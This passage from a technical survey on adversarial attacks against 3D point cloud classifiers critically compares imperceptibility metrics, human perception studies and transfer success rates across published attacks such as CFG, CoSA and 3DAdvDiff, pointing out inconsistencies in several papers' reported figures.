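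The paper concludes that its method causes the least geometric distortion of the transfer attacks compared. Its table supports this in most cases, but an exception is FGSM in the CurveNet column, with a Chamfer distance of 0.0060 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.050. The same attack with the same surrogate has a Chamfer distance of 0.0293 in the PointNet++ column, which is odd because a transfer attack generates its point clouds before they are tested on the target. The ε budget of 0.32 also puts the baselines at a disadvantage, because it lets a point move almost a third of the cube's width along each axis and so does little to keep their clouds close to the originals.

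Other entries are probably misprints. A one-sided CD is an average of distances and the HD from the same side is their maximum, so the CD cannot be larger. But in a test with randomly deleted points, PGD has a CD of 0.0989 and an HD of 0.0483. The HD is probably 0.483 with a misplaced decimal point. For chairs attacked on PointNet++, the CD is 0.008 in one table and 0.06 in another. If the second table is also in hundredths, its value is 0.0006, and the two still disagree.

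### Curvature and spacing

If every point on a tabletop moves up by 0.01, the tabletop is slightly higher but looks the same. If half the points move up by 0.01 and half move down by 0.01, it becomes rough. The mean squared error, the Hausdorff distance and both directions of the Chamfer distance are the same in both cases.

Curvature measures can distinguish neighbouring points that moved in opposite directions from neighbours that moved together. In GeoA3's curvature term, two neighbours 0.05 apart on a flat surface that moved in opposite directions, leaving them offset by 0.02 perpendicular to it, contribute 0.02/√(0.05² + 0.02²), or about 0.37. If both moved the same way, they contribute zero. A curvature measure also cannot detect that a chair's back has grown by a third, because a flat panel stays flat when it gets bigger.

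Wen and colleagues evaluate the results with a related measure, geometric regularity:

$$R(X')=\max_{p\in X'}\frac1k\sum_{q\in N(p)}\lVert q-\text{proj}_{T(p)}\,q\rVert_2$$

Here T(p) is the plane that best fits the k nearest neighbours of p, and each term is one neighbour's distance from that plane. The maximum is the value at the roughest spot on the object. In attacks on PointNet, R was 0.177 for Xiang and colleagues' method, 0.166 for an iterative gradient attack, 0.160 for KNN and 0.097 for GeoA3. Removing the Hausdorff term from GeoA3 raised R to 0.159, while removing the curvature term raised it only to 0.106. R doesn't measure change from the original, so an unaltered object with a thin edge can also have a high value.

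Uniformity measures deal with the spacing of points. Wen and colleagues use this one as a training loss:

$$U(X')=\text{mean}_i\,(A_iB_i),\qquad A_i=(m_i-\bar m)^2/\bar m,\qquad B_i=\text{mean}_j\,\big[(d_{ij}-\bar d_i)^2/\bar d_i\big]$$

A small ball around each point i contains $m_i$ points, where the expected number is $\bar m$. The distance from the j-th point in the ball to its closest neighbour is $d_{ij}$, which would be $\bar d_i$ if the points were perfectly evenly spaced. $A_i$ is large when the ball contains too many or too few points, and $B_i$ is large when the points inside it bunch up. The formula for U multiplies $A_i$ by $B_i$, so a ball with exactly the expected number of points contributes nothing, even if those points are badly bunched. A smooth change of shape also has little effect on U if the spacing stays even.

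Nampoothiry and colleagues compare eleven attacks by a uniformity score and by CSD, the difference between the standard deviations of curvature in the two clouds. If each cloud has a single standard deviation, roughening a flat area could cancel out smoothing a corner. Lower is better on both measures. These are their ModelNet40 results for the attacks described earlier:

| Attack | CSD, PointNet | Uniformity, PointNet | CSD, DGCNN | Uniformity, DGCNN |
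|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (ℓ∞) | 2.63 | 0.313 | 2.72 | 0.311 |
| Xiang and colleagues, moved points | 0.95 | 0.297 | 1.02 | 0.292 |
| KNN | 2.31 | 0.370 | 3.23 | 0.399 |
| GeoA3 | 1.71 | 0.292 | 1.03 | 0.289 |
| SI-Adv | 1.46 | 0.306 | 2.32 | 0.556 |
| HiT-ADV | 0.47 | 0.288 | 0.19 | 0.287 |
| Topo-ADV | 1.23 | 0.012 | 2.85 | 0.014 |

Topo-ADV, the attack by Nampoothiry and colleagues, has the best uniformity score of the eleven attacks and close to the worst CSD when DGCNN is the target. On the ShapeNet part dataset with DGCNN, it has the highest CSD, 3.87. Nampoothiry and colleagues interpret the low uniformity score as a sign that people would accept the shapes, because people notice uneven density, but they report no test with people.

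The ten other attacks use very different methods, yet all score above 0.28 on uniformity, while Topo-ADV scores about 0.01. Different code or differently sampled clouds could produce such a gap. The clean clouds' score would help to show whether they did, but the table doesn't include it.

In a separate comparison, the attack based on critical feature guidance has a CD of 0.32, an HD of 0.36 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.22, while Topo-ADV has 0.0024, 0.23 and 0.54. An altered point cannot be further from its nearest original neighbour than it has moved, and it cannot have moved further than the ℓ2 norm of the whole change. An HD of 0.36 is therefore impossible with an ℓ2 norm of 0.22, unless the figures use different formulas or scales. Because of this inconsistency, the apparent hundredfold improvement in CD is not good evidence that Topo-ADV is harder to see.

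### Generated shapes without an original

All of these distances need an original, which a generated shape lacks. There are at least two candidates for the reference.

An adversarial shape completed from a fragment can be compared with two references. The first is the real object the fragment came from. A large distance from it may be harmless, since one fragment can have many valid completions. The second is an unguided twin, the shape the model would have produced from the same fragment and random numbers without the adversarial guidance. The distance to the twin isolates the effect of that guidance.

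Dai and Xiao acknowledge that a fair comparison with other attacks is hard for this reason. They measure the difference between "benign samples" and adversarial examples "with fixed sampling", which most likely means the unguided twin. For the other attacks, the reference is the original cloud. These are their results on ShapeNet, with AdvPC and PF-Attack as two earlier attacks built for transfer:

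| Attack | HD | CD (× 10⁻²) | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.136 | 0.46 | 2.71 |
| KNN | 0.105 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| GeoA3 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| SI-Adv | 0.071 | 0.33 | 3.08 |
| AdvPC | 0.028 | 0.27 | 2.04 |
| PF-Attack | 0.046 | 0.25 | 1.85 |
| 3DAdvDiff, full version | 0.098 | 0.14 | 1.18 |

Of the seven attacks, the diffusion attack is the least visible by MSE, the second least by CD and the fifth least by HD. This pattern suggests case B, where most points are close to their reference and a few are well away from it. Reporting only MSE or only HD would therefore give different impressions of how visible the attack is.

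Dai and Xiao don't give formulas, but the perturbation budget limits the possible values. With ε = 0.16 on each coordinate, no squared distance can exceed 0.077, so PGD's HD of 0.136 must be unsquared. An MSE of 2.71 is also too large for this budget, so the MSE figures must have been multiplied by a factor that the table doesn't state.

The comparison with a twin also misses the worst failure. If the unguided completion of a chair fragment already looks like a sofa, the guided version can have a small HD even though a person would call both sofas. The 200 fixed points are identical in the two shapes, which also lowers the averages slightly.

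When the attack generates the whole shape, without a fragment that fixes part of it in place, Hausdorff distance (HD) rises from 0.098 to 0.80, Chamfer distance (CD) from 0.14 to 0.36 and mean squared error (MSE) from 1.18 to 3.05. If objects fit in a ball of radius 1, an HD of 0.80 means that the furthest point is 40% of the ball's width from the reference. Dai and Xiao report in their supplement that the faster DDIM sampler raises CD only from 0.14 to 0.18.

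### What people notice

Few studies seem to have tested adversarial point clouds on people. The most informative is by Wen and colleagues, who recruited 128 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trial showed snapshots of a clean cloud and two adversarial versions of it, one made by GeoA3 and one by the attack of Xiang and colleagues, in random order. All the adversarial clouds fooled PointNet. Participants chose the version that looked more like the clean cloud, and each could complete at most 30 trials. They chose the GeoA3 version in 82.06% of the 1,500 trials.

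Chance is not a plausible explanation for a preference this large, even allowing for the same people answering several questions. But the task measured only relative similarity. Participants did not have to say whether a cloud looked altered or what object it represented, so the version they preferred could still have been obviously damaged.

The result is most useful as a test of the distances, and several of them disagree with the participants. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues described earlier, the attack of Xiang and colleagues had a smaller HD and ℓ2 distance on PointNet than GeoA3, and the CSD results for PointNet also favour that attack. Geometric regularity agrees with the participants, though the team that ran the study also designed that measure. These experiments used separate runs of the attacks, possibly with different settings, so they suggest a conflict but do not prove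 one. *Eidos* states that earlier work had not examined in detail how the measures relate to one another.

Without such tests, researchers judge visibility by looking at pictures, and they disagree. Wen and colleagues judge GeoA3's changes to be the least perceptible of the attacks they compare. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) calls GeoA3's changes "easily noticeable by humans" and its own imperceptible, based on selected examples.

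Two studies of backdoor attacks use a more direct design. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants altered samples in the training data so that the classifier later responds to a hidden trigger. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) mixed clean and altered clouds, and 20 participants scored from 1 to 5 how likely it was that samples had been modified. The scores for the clean clouds show how often people suspect an unaltered shape. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) also used 20 participants, all with a background in computer science. They saw ten groups of images from several viewpoints, each group with a labelled clean reference and five altered versions to score. Showing the reference makes this a stricter test of visibility, but participants did not score any clean clouds.

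### How the picture changes the answer

People in these studies judge an image of the cloud, so their judgments depend on how the software draws it. In a 600-pixel-wide image of an object 2 units across, each point in case A shifts by 3 pixels. With 10-pixel dots, the old and new positions mostly overlap, but with 2-pixel dots they don't overlap at all. Dot size has the opposite effect in case B, where the stray point is 150 pixels from the surface. A 10-pixel dot there is conspicuous, while a 2-pixel dot could pass for a speck on the screen. An author can therefore make either kind of attack harder to notice by choosing the dot size.

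How visible a change is also depends on the viewpoint. A point that moves straight towards the camera hardly shifts in the picture, and one that hovers in front of the object is hard to distinguish from the surface behind it. From the side, the same point stands out against the background. People judge a point cloud largely by its outline, so changes are hardest to hide in views that put stray points there. A single image may miss those views, so a study should let people rotate the cloud or show it from several fixed angles.

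### Whether people still give the same label

Whether a change is visible is a separate question from whether it preserves the label. In Case B, the stray point above the table is easy to see, but the object is still a table. A smooth, clean shape may belong to another class even though it shows no sign of tampering. Preserving the label matters more for generated shapes, because there may be no original to compare them with.

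The direct test is to show people the adversarial shape by itself and ask what it is. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) did this with textured 3D objects instead of point clouds. It altered each of 30 objects once in shape and once in texture, which gave 60 questions. Ten workers answered each question by choosing the object's category, with no time limit. Neither Dai and Xiao nor Zhao and colleagues report such a test.

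For a diffusion attack, the test would also need clean objects and unguided completions, mixed in at random. A thousand loose points can be hard to recognise even when unaltered, and people's error rate on the clean objects measures this difficulty. The unguided completions show how often the diffusion model changes the label people give an object, even without an attack. Participants also need a "can't tell" option, or correct guesses will count as preserved labels.

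The success rate should then count only the shapes that fool the classifier and that people still label correctly. If a classifier mislabels 85 of 100 adversarial chairs, and people still recognize 60 of those 85 as chairs, the attack has succeeded 60 times. Multiplying the original success rate by the share of all shapes that people still label correctly would not give the same answer, because the shapes that fool the classifier are probably also the ones that people find doubtful.

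### What to report

A claim about visibility can be checked if it comes with the following:

- **Scaling.** State whether objects fit a ball of radius 1 or a unit cube, and how many points they have. Halving the size of an object halves every unsquared distance and quarters every squared one.
- **Formula.** Give the direction, the power, whether the distances are summed or averaged, and any multiplier in the table. CD and HD in both directions cover most of the gaps in the worked example, and a curvature measure adds roughness.
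- **Reference shape.** For a generated object, give the distance to the source object and to the unguided twin. The distance between two clean samples of the same surface is a useful baseline for both.
- **Label check.** Give the number of participants, the question, the rendering, the results on clean shapes, and the success rate among shapes that kept their label.

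## Measuring whether an attack carries over to other classifiers

Adversarial point clouds made to fool one classifier, the surrogate, often fail to fool another, the target. In one recent comparison on ModelNet40, clouds that fooled PointNet more than 90% of the time fooled DGCNN between 1% and 55% of the time, depending on the attack. Published rates also vary for the same attack, with PGD clouds made on PointNet fooling PointNet++ 1% of the time in one test and 70% in another.

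### The procedure

A transfer test needs several classifiers with different designs, all trained on the same data. The tester takes one as the surrogate, uses it to make a set of adversarial clouds, and gives those clouds to all the others. Repeating this with each classifier as the surrogate fills a matrix, with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. The diagonal, where the surrogate and target are the same, holds the white-box rates.

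*AdvPC* (2019) presents its results as such a matrix and finds that attacks made on DGCNN transfer better than those made on the other networks. Each cell averages the success rate over a range of perturbation budgets. This average summarizes an attack's overall strength, but it isn't comparable to a rate measured at ε = 0.18 alone.

One row of transfer results is not enough, because an attack can transfer much better in one direction than the other. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* reports that clouds made on PointNet with its CFG attack fooled the single-scale version of PointNet++ (SSG) 80.6% of the time at ε = 0.18. In the opposite direction, the rate was 18.1%.

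The choice of targets also affects the average. CFG's mean over the twelve off-diagonal cells is 53.1%, but two of those cells test attacks made against one version of PointNet++ on the other version. Without those two cells, the mean is 48.0%.

The tester has to finalize the attack's settings before seeing any target's output. Someone who tries several versions and keeps the one that works best on the target is running a query attack, even if each version on its own makes no queries.

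A small test set makes it hard to tell whether one attack transfers better than another. The CFG experiments on ModelNet40 use 250 clouds, 25 from each of ten classes. With 250 clouds, a success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a lead of 3 or 4 points over another attack is weak evidence.

### Two ways to inflate the rate

Suppose a target classifier misclassifies 8 of 100 clean shapes, and 20 of the same 100 after the attack. If those 20 include the original 8, the attack caused 12 errors among the 92 shapes the target had classified correctly, a success rate of 13%. Dividing all 20 errors by 100 would give 20%, because it also counts the errors the target made without the attack. This overstatement is larger for weak attacks. With 9 errors after the attack instead of 20, the success rate would be 1%, but dividing all errors by 100 would give 9%.

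Dai and Xiao compute the success rate from the target's accuracy, so they most likely count every error. On the whole ShapeNet test set, the PGD clouds they made using PointNet have a success rate of 10.8% on PointNet++. They don't give PointNet++'s error rate on clean ShapeNet clouds, but on clean ModelNet40 clouds it is 9.3%. If the ShapeNet figure is similar, hardly any of the 10.8% is due to the attack carrying over.

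Rates in the same table can also have different denominators. The CFG paper copies rates of 8.4%, 10.4% and 6.8% for the attack of Xiang and colleagues from an earlier paper. These rates correspond to 21, 26 and 17 clouds out of 250. CFG's rate of 72.6% would correspond to 181.5 clouds out of 250, which isn't a whole number, so it must be an average over repeated runs or leave some clouds out, perhaps those that the target misclassifies even without the attack. The paper doesn't specify which.

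The other trap is an average that includes the surrogates. Dai and Xiao applied their improvements, which use PointNet, DGCNN and PRC as surrogates, to three older attacks. They average only over the five classifiers that supplied no gradients, which is the right way to do it. Adding DGCNN and PRC to the average changes the order:

| Attack with the improvements | Mean ASR, five unseen classifiers | Mean ASR with DGCNN and PRC added |
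|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| SI-Adv | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| AdvPC | 33.8% | 44.0% |

PGD has the lowest average success rate on unseen classifiers but the highest when the average includes its two surrogates, because it fools those two very reliably.

### Why attacks fail to carry over

The toy classifier from earlier takes points at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and outputs "A" if the largest coordinate is above 0.9. Suppose a second classifier outputs "A" if the average coordinate is above 0.5. Both label the original cloud "A", since its average is 0.57. The gradient attack on the first classifier moves the third point to 0.84. This fools the first classifier, but the average only drops to 0.51, so the second one still outputs "A".

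The attack does not carry over because the first classifier's gradient is (0, 0, 1), while the second's is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Following the first gradient moves only the third point, but the second classifier depends on all three. Moving all three points down by 0.11 would fool both classifiers, and no point would move as far as the third point did in the original attack.

Real attacks have the same problem with many more coordinates. *Improving transferability of 3D adversarial attacks with scale and shear transformations* (2022) attributes the weak transfer of attacks in the Carlini-Wagner form to overfitting, meaning that the optimiser finds a change suited to the surrogate's weights. The loss depends only on the surrogate, so it does not favour changes that would also fool other classifiers.

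A larger budget alone doesn't fix poor transfer. An attack that stops when the surrogate's predicted label changes will stop in the same place whether it may move points by 0.18 or by 0.45. With only its misclassification loss, the CFG attack transferred from PointNet to PointNet++ (SSG) 14.9% of the time at a budget of 0.18 and 16.3% at 0.45.

### Attacks that must survive a change

One remedy is to demand more of the adversarial cloud. It has to fool the surrogate as it stands and also after some alteration T. In outline, the attacker maximises

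$$J\big(f(x'),y\big)+w\,J\big(f(T(x')),y\big)$$

where $w$ is the weight of the second demand. A change that exploits a quirk of the surrogate is likely to disappear under T, so the optimiser has to find a sturdier one.

In AdvPC, T passes the cloud through an autoencoder, which tends to smooth out fine irregularities, so the attack can't rely on them. In AOF, the attack from *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, T keeps only the cloud's low frequencies, which capture its broad shape. The two methods are similar, but only AdvPC needs a trained autoencoder.

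*Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes PF-Attack, which alters the perturbation instead of the cloud. It randomly splits the perturbation into sub-perturbations and combines their losses with the loss of the whole. If a part of the perturbation has to push the surrogate towards an error, the whole will usually go well past the surrogate's decision boundary, which helps when the target's boundary lies somewhat further out.

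OPS draws the alteration at random. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, build a stochastic optimisation problem from input transformations and random perturbations. An objective of this kind has the general form

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{o,\,\xi}\Big[J\big(f(o(x+\delta+\xi)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

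where δ is the adversarial change, ξ is a small random perturbation, and $o$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale. The attacker can't compute the expectation exactly, so each step averages the gradient over a few random draws.

The transformation can be treated as part of the classifier. A network that rotates its input before applying $f$ is a slightly different classifier, so averaging over rotations amounts to attacking a family of surrogates while training only one. Guo and colleagues call this model augmentation. Dai and Xiao's random half-samples are another example, in which $o$ deletes points.

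The attacker can also choose the transformation deliberately. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* trains a small module to find transformations that undo the attack, then optimises the attack to withstand them. The paper reports that this raised transfer success by 37% to 40%, depending on the target.

### Attacks on shared features

CFG starts from the observation that different classifiers assign high saliency to similar regions of an object, such as the nose, wings and tail of an airplane. If the networks depend on the same parts, an attack on the features that represent those parts should harm all of them. The attack minimises

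$$-J\big(f(x'),y\big)+\alpha\sum_j G_j\,A_j(x')+\beta\,D_C(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $A_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in a middle layer of the surrogate, and $G_j$ is a gradient that measures how much the feature influences the decision. The middle term suppresses influential features more strongly than others. The last term is the Chamfer distance, and the weights are α = 0.8 and β = 10.

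With DGCNN as the surrogate, attacks transferred best when they used the second of its four convolutional layers. The CFG paper suggests that the first layer has not yet formed useful features and that later layers are too specific to the surrogate.

The printed algorithm also keeps only movement along the surface normal, the opposite of SI-Adv, and limits the length of that movement to ε. A limit on each coordinate would allow a length of up to ε√3, so CFG at 0.18 can't move points as far as most attacks with the same nominal budget.

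The feature term accounts for most of CFG's success. At ε = 0.18, adding it to the misclassification loss raised the transfer success rate of attacks made on PointNet from 14.9% to 81.6% against PointNet++ (SSG), and from 0.2% to 37.5% against DGCNN. The Chamfer term had little effect on either rate.

### CoSA and its latent directions

*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSA, a three-stage attack that moves the search into an autoencoder's latent space, as ShapeAdv did.

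1. It encodes all the clouds of a class as codes of 384 numbers, groups them into five clusters, and takes the cluster centres as prototypes. These form the columns of a matrix $D_y$.
2. It approximates the code of the cloud under attack by a weighted mix of the prototypes, $D_y\alpha^*$, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights near zero.
3. It shifts the prototypes by $U\Gamma$, where the three columns of $U$ are directions in latent space and $\Gamma$ sets how far each prototype moves along them.

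The weights $\alpha^*$ stay fixed while the attack solves

$$\min_{U,\Gamma}\;L_{\text{mis}}\big(f,\text{Dec}(z'),y\big)+\lambda_1L_{\text{per}}\big(x,\text{Dec}(z')\big)+\lambda_2\lVert\Gamma\rVert_*+\lambda_3\lVert U^\top U-I\rVert_F^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z'=(D_y+U\Gamma)\,\alpha^*,\qquad \lVert\text{Dec}(z')-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Dec is the decoder. $L_{\text{mis}}$ falls as the surrogate's loss rises, and $L_{\text{per}}$ is the Chamfer distance plus a tenth of the Hausdorff distance. The nuclear norm $\lVert\Gamma\rVert_*$, the sum of the singular values of Γ, favours shifts that use few directions. The last term keeps the directions at right angles to each other and of unit length. The weights are 1, 0.0001 and 0.001.

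The restriction to three coordinated directions is meant to prevent changes that suit only the surrogate, but in the objective as printed it doesn't rule out any latent code. That objective concerns a single cloud and lets the attack choose the directions. The total shift $U\Gamma\alpha^*$ is one vector of 384 numbers, and choosing the right direction for one column of $U$ can make it any such vector. The restriction would rule out latent codes only if many clouds had to share the same $U$.

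The ablation fits this reading. When attacks made on PointNet were tested on DGCNN at ε = 0.18, an unconstrained latent attack succeeded 27.4% of the time. Using the prototypes alone raised this to 52.3%, and adding the low-rank shift raised it only to 55.1%. Nearly all of the gain comes from replacing the point cloud's own latent code with a mix of prototypes.

That replacement alters the shape before any attack begins, so the experiment needs a control. In ShapeAdv, as described earlier, plain reconstruction could account for a third to a half of the transfer rate. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the target classifiers misclassify $\text{Dec}(D_y\alpha^*)$ with no adversarial shift. The rate might be low, because a mix of prototypes should look typical of its class, but the 52.3% is hard to interpret without that figure.

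Some attacks don't need a surrogate classifier. In *NoPain*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) attribute poor transfer to overfitting to the surrogate's parameters, and generate adversarial point clouds from the data distribution instead.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Tang and colleagues compare CoSA with eight earlier attacks at the two usual budgets, ε = 0.18 and ε = 0.45. These are the ModelNet40 success rates for clouds crafted against PointNet, with the smaller budget before the slash. MAT-Adv is the attack from *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*.

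| Attack | DGCNN (%) | PCT (%) | PointMamba (%) | CD (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.4 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 5.2 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 0.04 |
| KNN | 6.0 / 6.4 | 6.9 / 6.9 | 5.6 / 5.7 | 0.46 |
| AdvPC | 22.4 / 22.6 | 16.3 / 16.2 | 29.0 / 28.9 | 0.89 |
| ShapeAdv | 23.5 / 26.2 | 21.7 / 22.1 | 19.1 / 19.3 | not given |
| PF-Attack | 24.8 / 28.8 | 23.4 / 28.7 | 38.2 / 48.5 | 2.53 |
| AOF | 29.4 / 30.9 | 25.7 / 26.9 | 36.5 / 36.7 | 1.66 |
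| MAT-Adv | 30.2 / 36.8 | 28.7 / 35.3 | 35.2 / 37.8 | not given |
| CFG | 39.3 / 49.3 | 30.4 / 48.6 | 50.8 / 56.8 | 3.56 |
| CoSA | 55.1 / 58.1 | 48.8 / 54.2 | 62.7 / 65.6 | 1.75 |

Most attacks that transfer better also move the points further. CFG's Chamfer distance is almost 90 times that of Xiang and colleagues' attack. Part of the progress since 2018 therefore comes from moving the points further within the permitted limit. CoSA is the main exception, because it transfers better than CFG with half the Chamfer distance.

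CoSA's lead over CFG is probably less certain than the table suggests. The transfer rates for CFG and PF-Attack on DGCNN and PCT match those in the CFG paper to the decimal at both budgets, yet CFG's white-box rate on PointNet is 90.4% in the table and 100% in the CFG paper. Tang and colleagues most likely copied the transfer rates, which come from 250 clouds in ten classes, although they describe their data as the full test set of 2,468 clouds in 40 classes. The CFG paper didn't test PointMamba, so the PointMamba rates can't have been copied from it and give the fairest comparison. On that classifier, CoSA leads by 12 points at ε = 0.18 and by 9 at ε = 0.45.

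CoSA's full matrix on ModelNet40 shows how much depends on the pair of networks:

| Surrogate | PointNet (%) | DGCNN (%) | PCT (%) | PointMamba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 97.7 / 100.0 | 55.1 / 58.1 | 48.8 / 54.2 | 62.7 / 65.6 |
| DGCNN | 39.7 / 48.5 | 97.6 / 99.0 | 45.7 / 56.2 | 73.4 / 75.9 |
| PCT | 35.5 / 38.6 | 58.6 / 58.1 | 97.7 / 98.5 | 74.3 / 72.9 |
| PointMamba | 39.1 / 44.3 | 45.5 / 48.7 | 33.2 / 39.3 | 96.2 / 97.0 |

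Making the budget ε 2.5 times as large, from 0.18 to 0.45, raises the off-diagonal mean by only 4 percentage points, from 51.0% to 55.0%.

PointMamba is the easiest target in every row, although Tang and colleagues describe it and PCT as the more challenging targets, which is true of PCT. PointNet, the oldest and simplest of the four classifiers, is the hardest target on average. This may be because PointNet processes each point separately, so disturbing the relations between neighbouring points, which DGCNN and PCT use, affects it less.

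PointMamba is also vulnerable to attacks other than CoSA. Even the old KNN attack, made on DGCNN, fools PointMamba 34.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for PCT. The dependence on point order discussed earlier might contribute, but these experiments don't test it. PointMamba is a poor surrogate for CFG. CFG clouds made on it fool the other three networks only 10% to 13% of the time at ε = 0.18.

A classifier's architecture family is also a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to transferred attacks. The CFG paper used adversarial examples generated on PointNet to attack two transformers at ε = 0.18, and succeeded 65.6% of the time on Point Transformer but only 30.4% on PCT. It reported 68.1% on PointConv and suggested that PointNet and PointConv share weaknesses. *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack* (2024) gives that idea little support, because its best attack from PointNet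 succeeded less often on PointConv (61.9%) than on PointNet++ (82.8%).

On ScanObjectNN, which contains real scans, nearly every attack transfers better. KNN's success rate from PointNet to DGCNN rises from 6.0% to 49.3%, and CoSA's from 55.1% to 66.2%. The CFG paper attributes the general rise to weaker target classifiers rather than better attacks. The classifiers probably get many real scans right by only a narrow margin, so a small perturbation is enough to change the prediction. Counting clean errors as successes can't fully explain the rise, because the attack of Xiang and colleagues still succeeds against PointMamba only 1.2% of the time, and a classifier of noisy scans surely misclassifies more clean clouds than that.

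Topo-ADV has no place in these tables, because Nampoothiry and colleagues report only white-box rates, which say nothing about transfer.

A common benchmark would solve problems such as copied baselines and mismatched test sets. Guo and colleagues found no public one for point clouds, so they built the 3D Transfer Attack Benchmark (3DTAB) to evaluate OPS. They report that OPS clearly outperforms earlier attacks on both images and point clouds, succeeding more often with less computation. The benchmark's wider value depends on whether other groups run their attacks on it, since a group that evaluates its own method has a conflict of interest.

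### Diffusion attacks against their rivals

Dai and Xiao compare 3DAdvDiff with six attacks that use PointNet as the surrogate, at ε = 0.16. For every attack, the table gives the mean over the same five classifiers, none of which is used as a surrogate: PointNet++, PointConv, CurveNet, PCT and GDANet. The ShapeNet column covers chairs, airplanes and cars, and the ModelNet40 column covers the eight largest classes.

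| Attack | Surrogates | ShapeNet | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 1.1% | 27.0% |
| KNN | 1 | 1.1% | 26.0% |
| GeoA3 | 1 | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| SI-Adv | 1 | 1.3% | 45.4% |
| AdvPC | 1 | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| PF-Attack | 1 | 7.2% | 46.2% |
| 3DAdvDiff, basic | 1 | 43.5% | 71.9% |
| 3DAdvDiff, full | 3 | 90.1% | 97.2% |

The basic version is the fairer comparison because, like PF-Attack, it learns only from PointNet. It still beats PF-Attack by 36 points on ShapeNet and 26 on ModelNet40. The choice among 20 views, discussed earlier, may explain some of this lead.

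PointNet is a poor surrogate for the older attacks. In the CFG paper's tests, AdvPC's success rate on PointNet++ (SSG) was 27.6% with PointNet as the surrogate and 64.4% with DGCNN. Dai and Xiao's full version uses DGCNN, while the older attacks don't, so the gap in the bottom row overstates the benefit of diffusion.

Nobody appears to have tested 3DAdvDiff alongside CFG or CoSA, and comparing results across papers is unreliable, even though the budgets are close and all the attacks can start from PointNet. On ModelNet40, basic 3DAdvDiff reaches 65.8% on DGCNN and 63.9% on PCT, compared with CoSA's 55.1% and 48.8%. But attacks that appear in both tables have different scores in each. PF-Attack does better in Dai and Xiao's test than in CoSA's, by 7 points on DGCNN and 12 on PCT, which suggests that Dai and Xiao's test is easier. AdvPC does worse in their test, by 13 points and 6, which suggests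 that it is harder. Differences between the tests could therefore account for 3DAdvDiff's leads of about 11 and 15 points over CoSA.

The comparison with the other diffusion attack is no more reliable. On ShapeNet chairs, Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 70% on PointNet++ and 64% on CurveNet. On the same class, full 3DAdvDiff reaches 94.5% and 88.6%, but basic 3DAdvDiff reaches only 60.6% and 9.8%. If Zhao and colleagues obtained their rates without querying the target classifiers, their attack carries over to CurveNet far better than basic 3DAdvDiff, which uses a single surrogate. However, they count shapes that the classifier already misclassified before the attack, and it is unclear which model they call CurveNet.

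### Large and small classes

In the ShapeNet test mentioned earlier, the five largest classes made up half of the data but only 14% of the successful PGD clouds. A cloud from one of the other 50 classes was therefore about six times as likely to succeed as a cloud from those five.

The method of averaging therefore matters. Dai and Xiao's PGD has a mean rate of 9.2% on the whole ShapeNet test set when every cloud counts equally. With the split above, that would be roughly 2.6% on the five large classes and 15.8% on the rest. If all the small classes have the same rate, counting every class equally gives 14.6% instead. Both averages are valid, but a paper has to state which one it used.

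Classifiers probably also make most of their errors on unmodified point clouds in the rare classes, so the attack success rates for those classes would include the most errors that the attack didn't cause. Reporting each class's attack success rate next to its error rate on unmodified point clouds would show how much of the rare classes' apparent vulnerability is due to the attack.

### One attack with rates from 1% to 70%

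All the following figures are for PGD clouds made on PointNet and tested on PointNet++.

| Source | Test shapes | Version | ε | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Xiao | ShapeNet chairs | SSG | 0.16 | 1.0% |
| | ShapeNet, whole test set | SSG | 0.16 | 10.8% |
| | ModelNet40 chairs | SSG | 0.16 | 11.6% |
| | ModelNet40, eight largest classes | SSG | 0.16 | 22.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ModelNet40 | MSG | 0.32 | 70.2% |

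If Dai and Xiao kept their settings the same throughout, we can use their rows to isolate two influences. Going from chairs to the whole ShapeNet test set changes only the mix of classes, and the rate rises from 1.0% to 10.8%, though some of that rise is clean error. On ModelNet40, going from chairs to the eight largest classes doubles the rate.

The rate for chairs rises from 1.0% on ShapeNet to 11.6% on ModelNet40, where both the dataset and the classifiers trained on it are different. Dai and Xiao attribute the higher rates on ModelNet40 to its test set, which takes 100 clouds from each of the largest classes instead of a fixed proportion. That sampling changes an average over classes, but it can't explain a difference within one class. ShapeNet's larger supply of training chairs is a more plausible explanation.

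These steps lead from 1% to 23%. Two other differences are not major causes of the remaining gap between 23% and 70%. Zhao and colleagues include clean errors in their 70%, but removing a clean error of about 9% would only lower it to 67%. They also use the multi-scale PointNet++, which should make transfer slightly harder, since both AdvPC and CFG did worse on it than on the single-scale version in the CFG paper.

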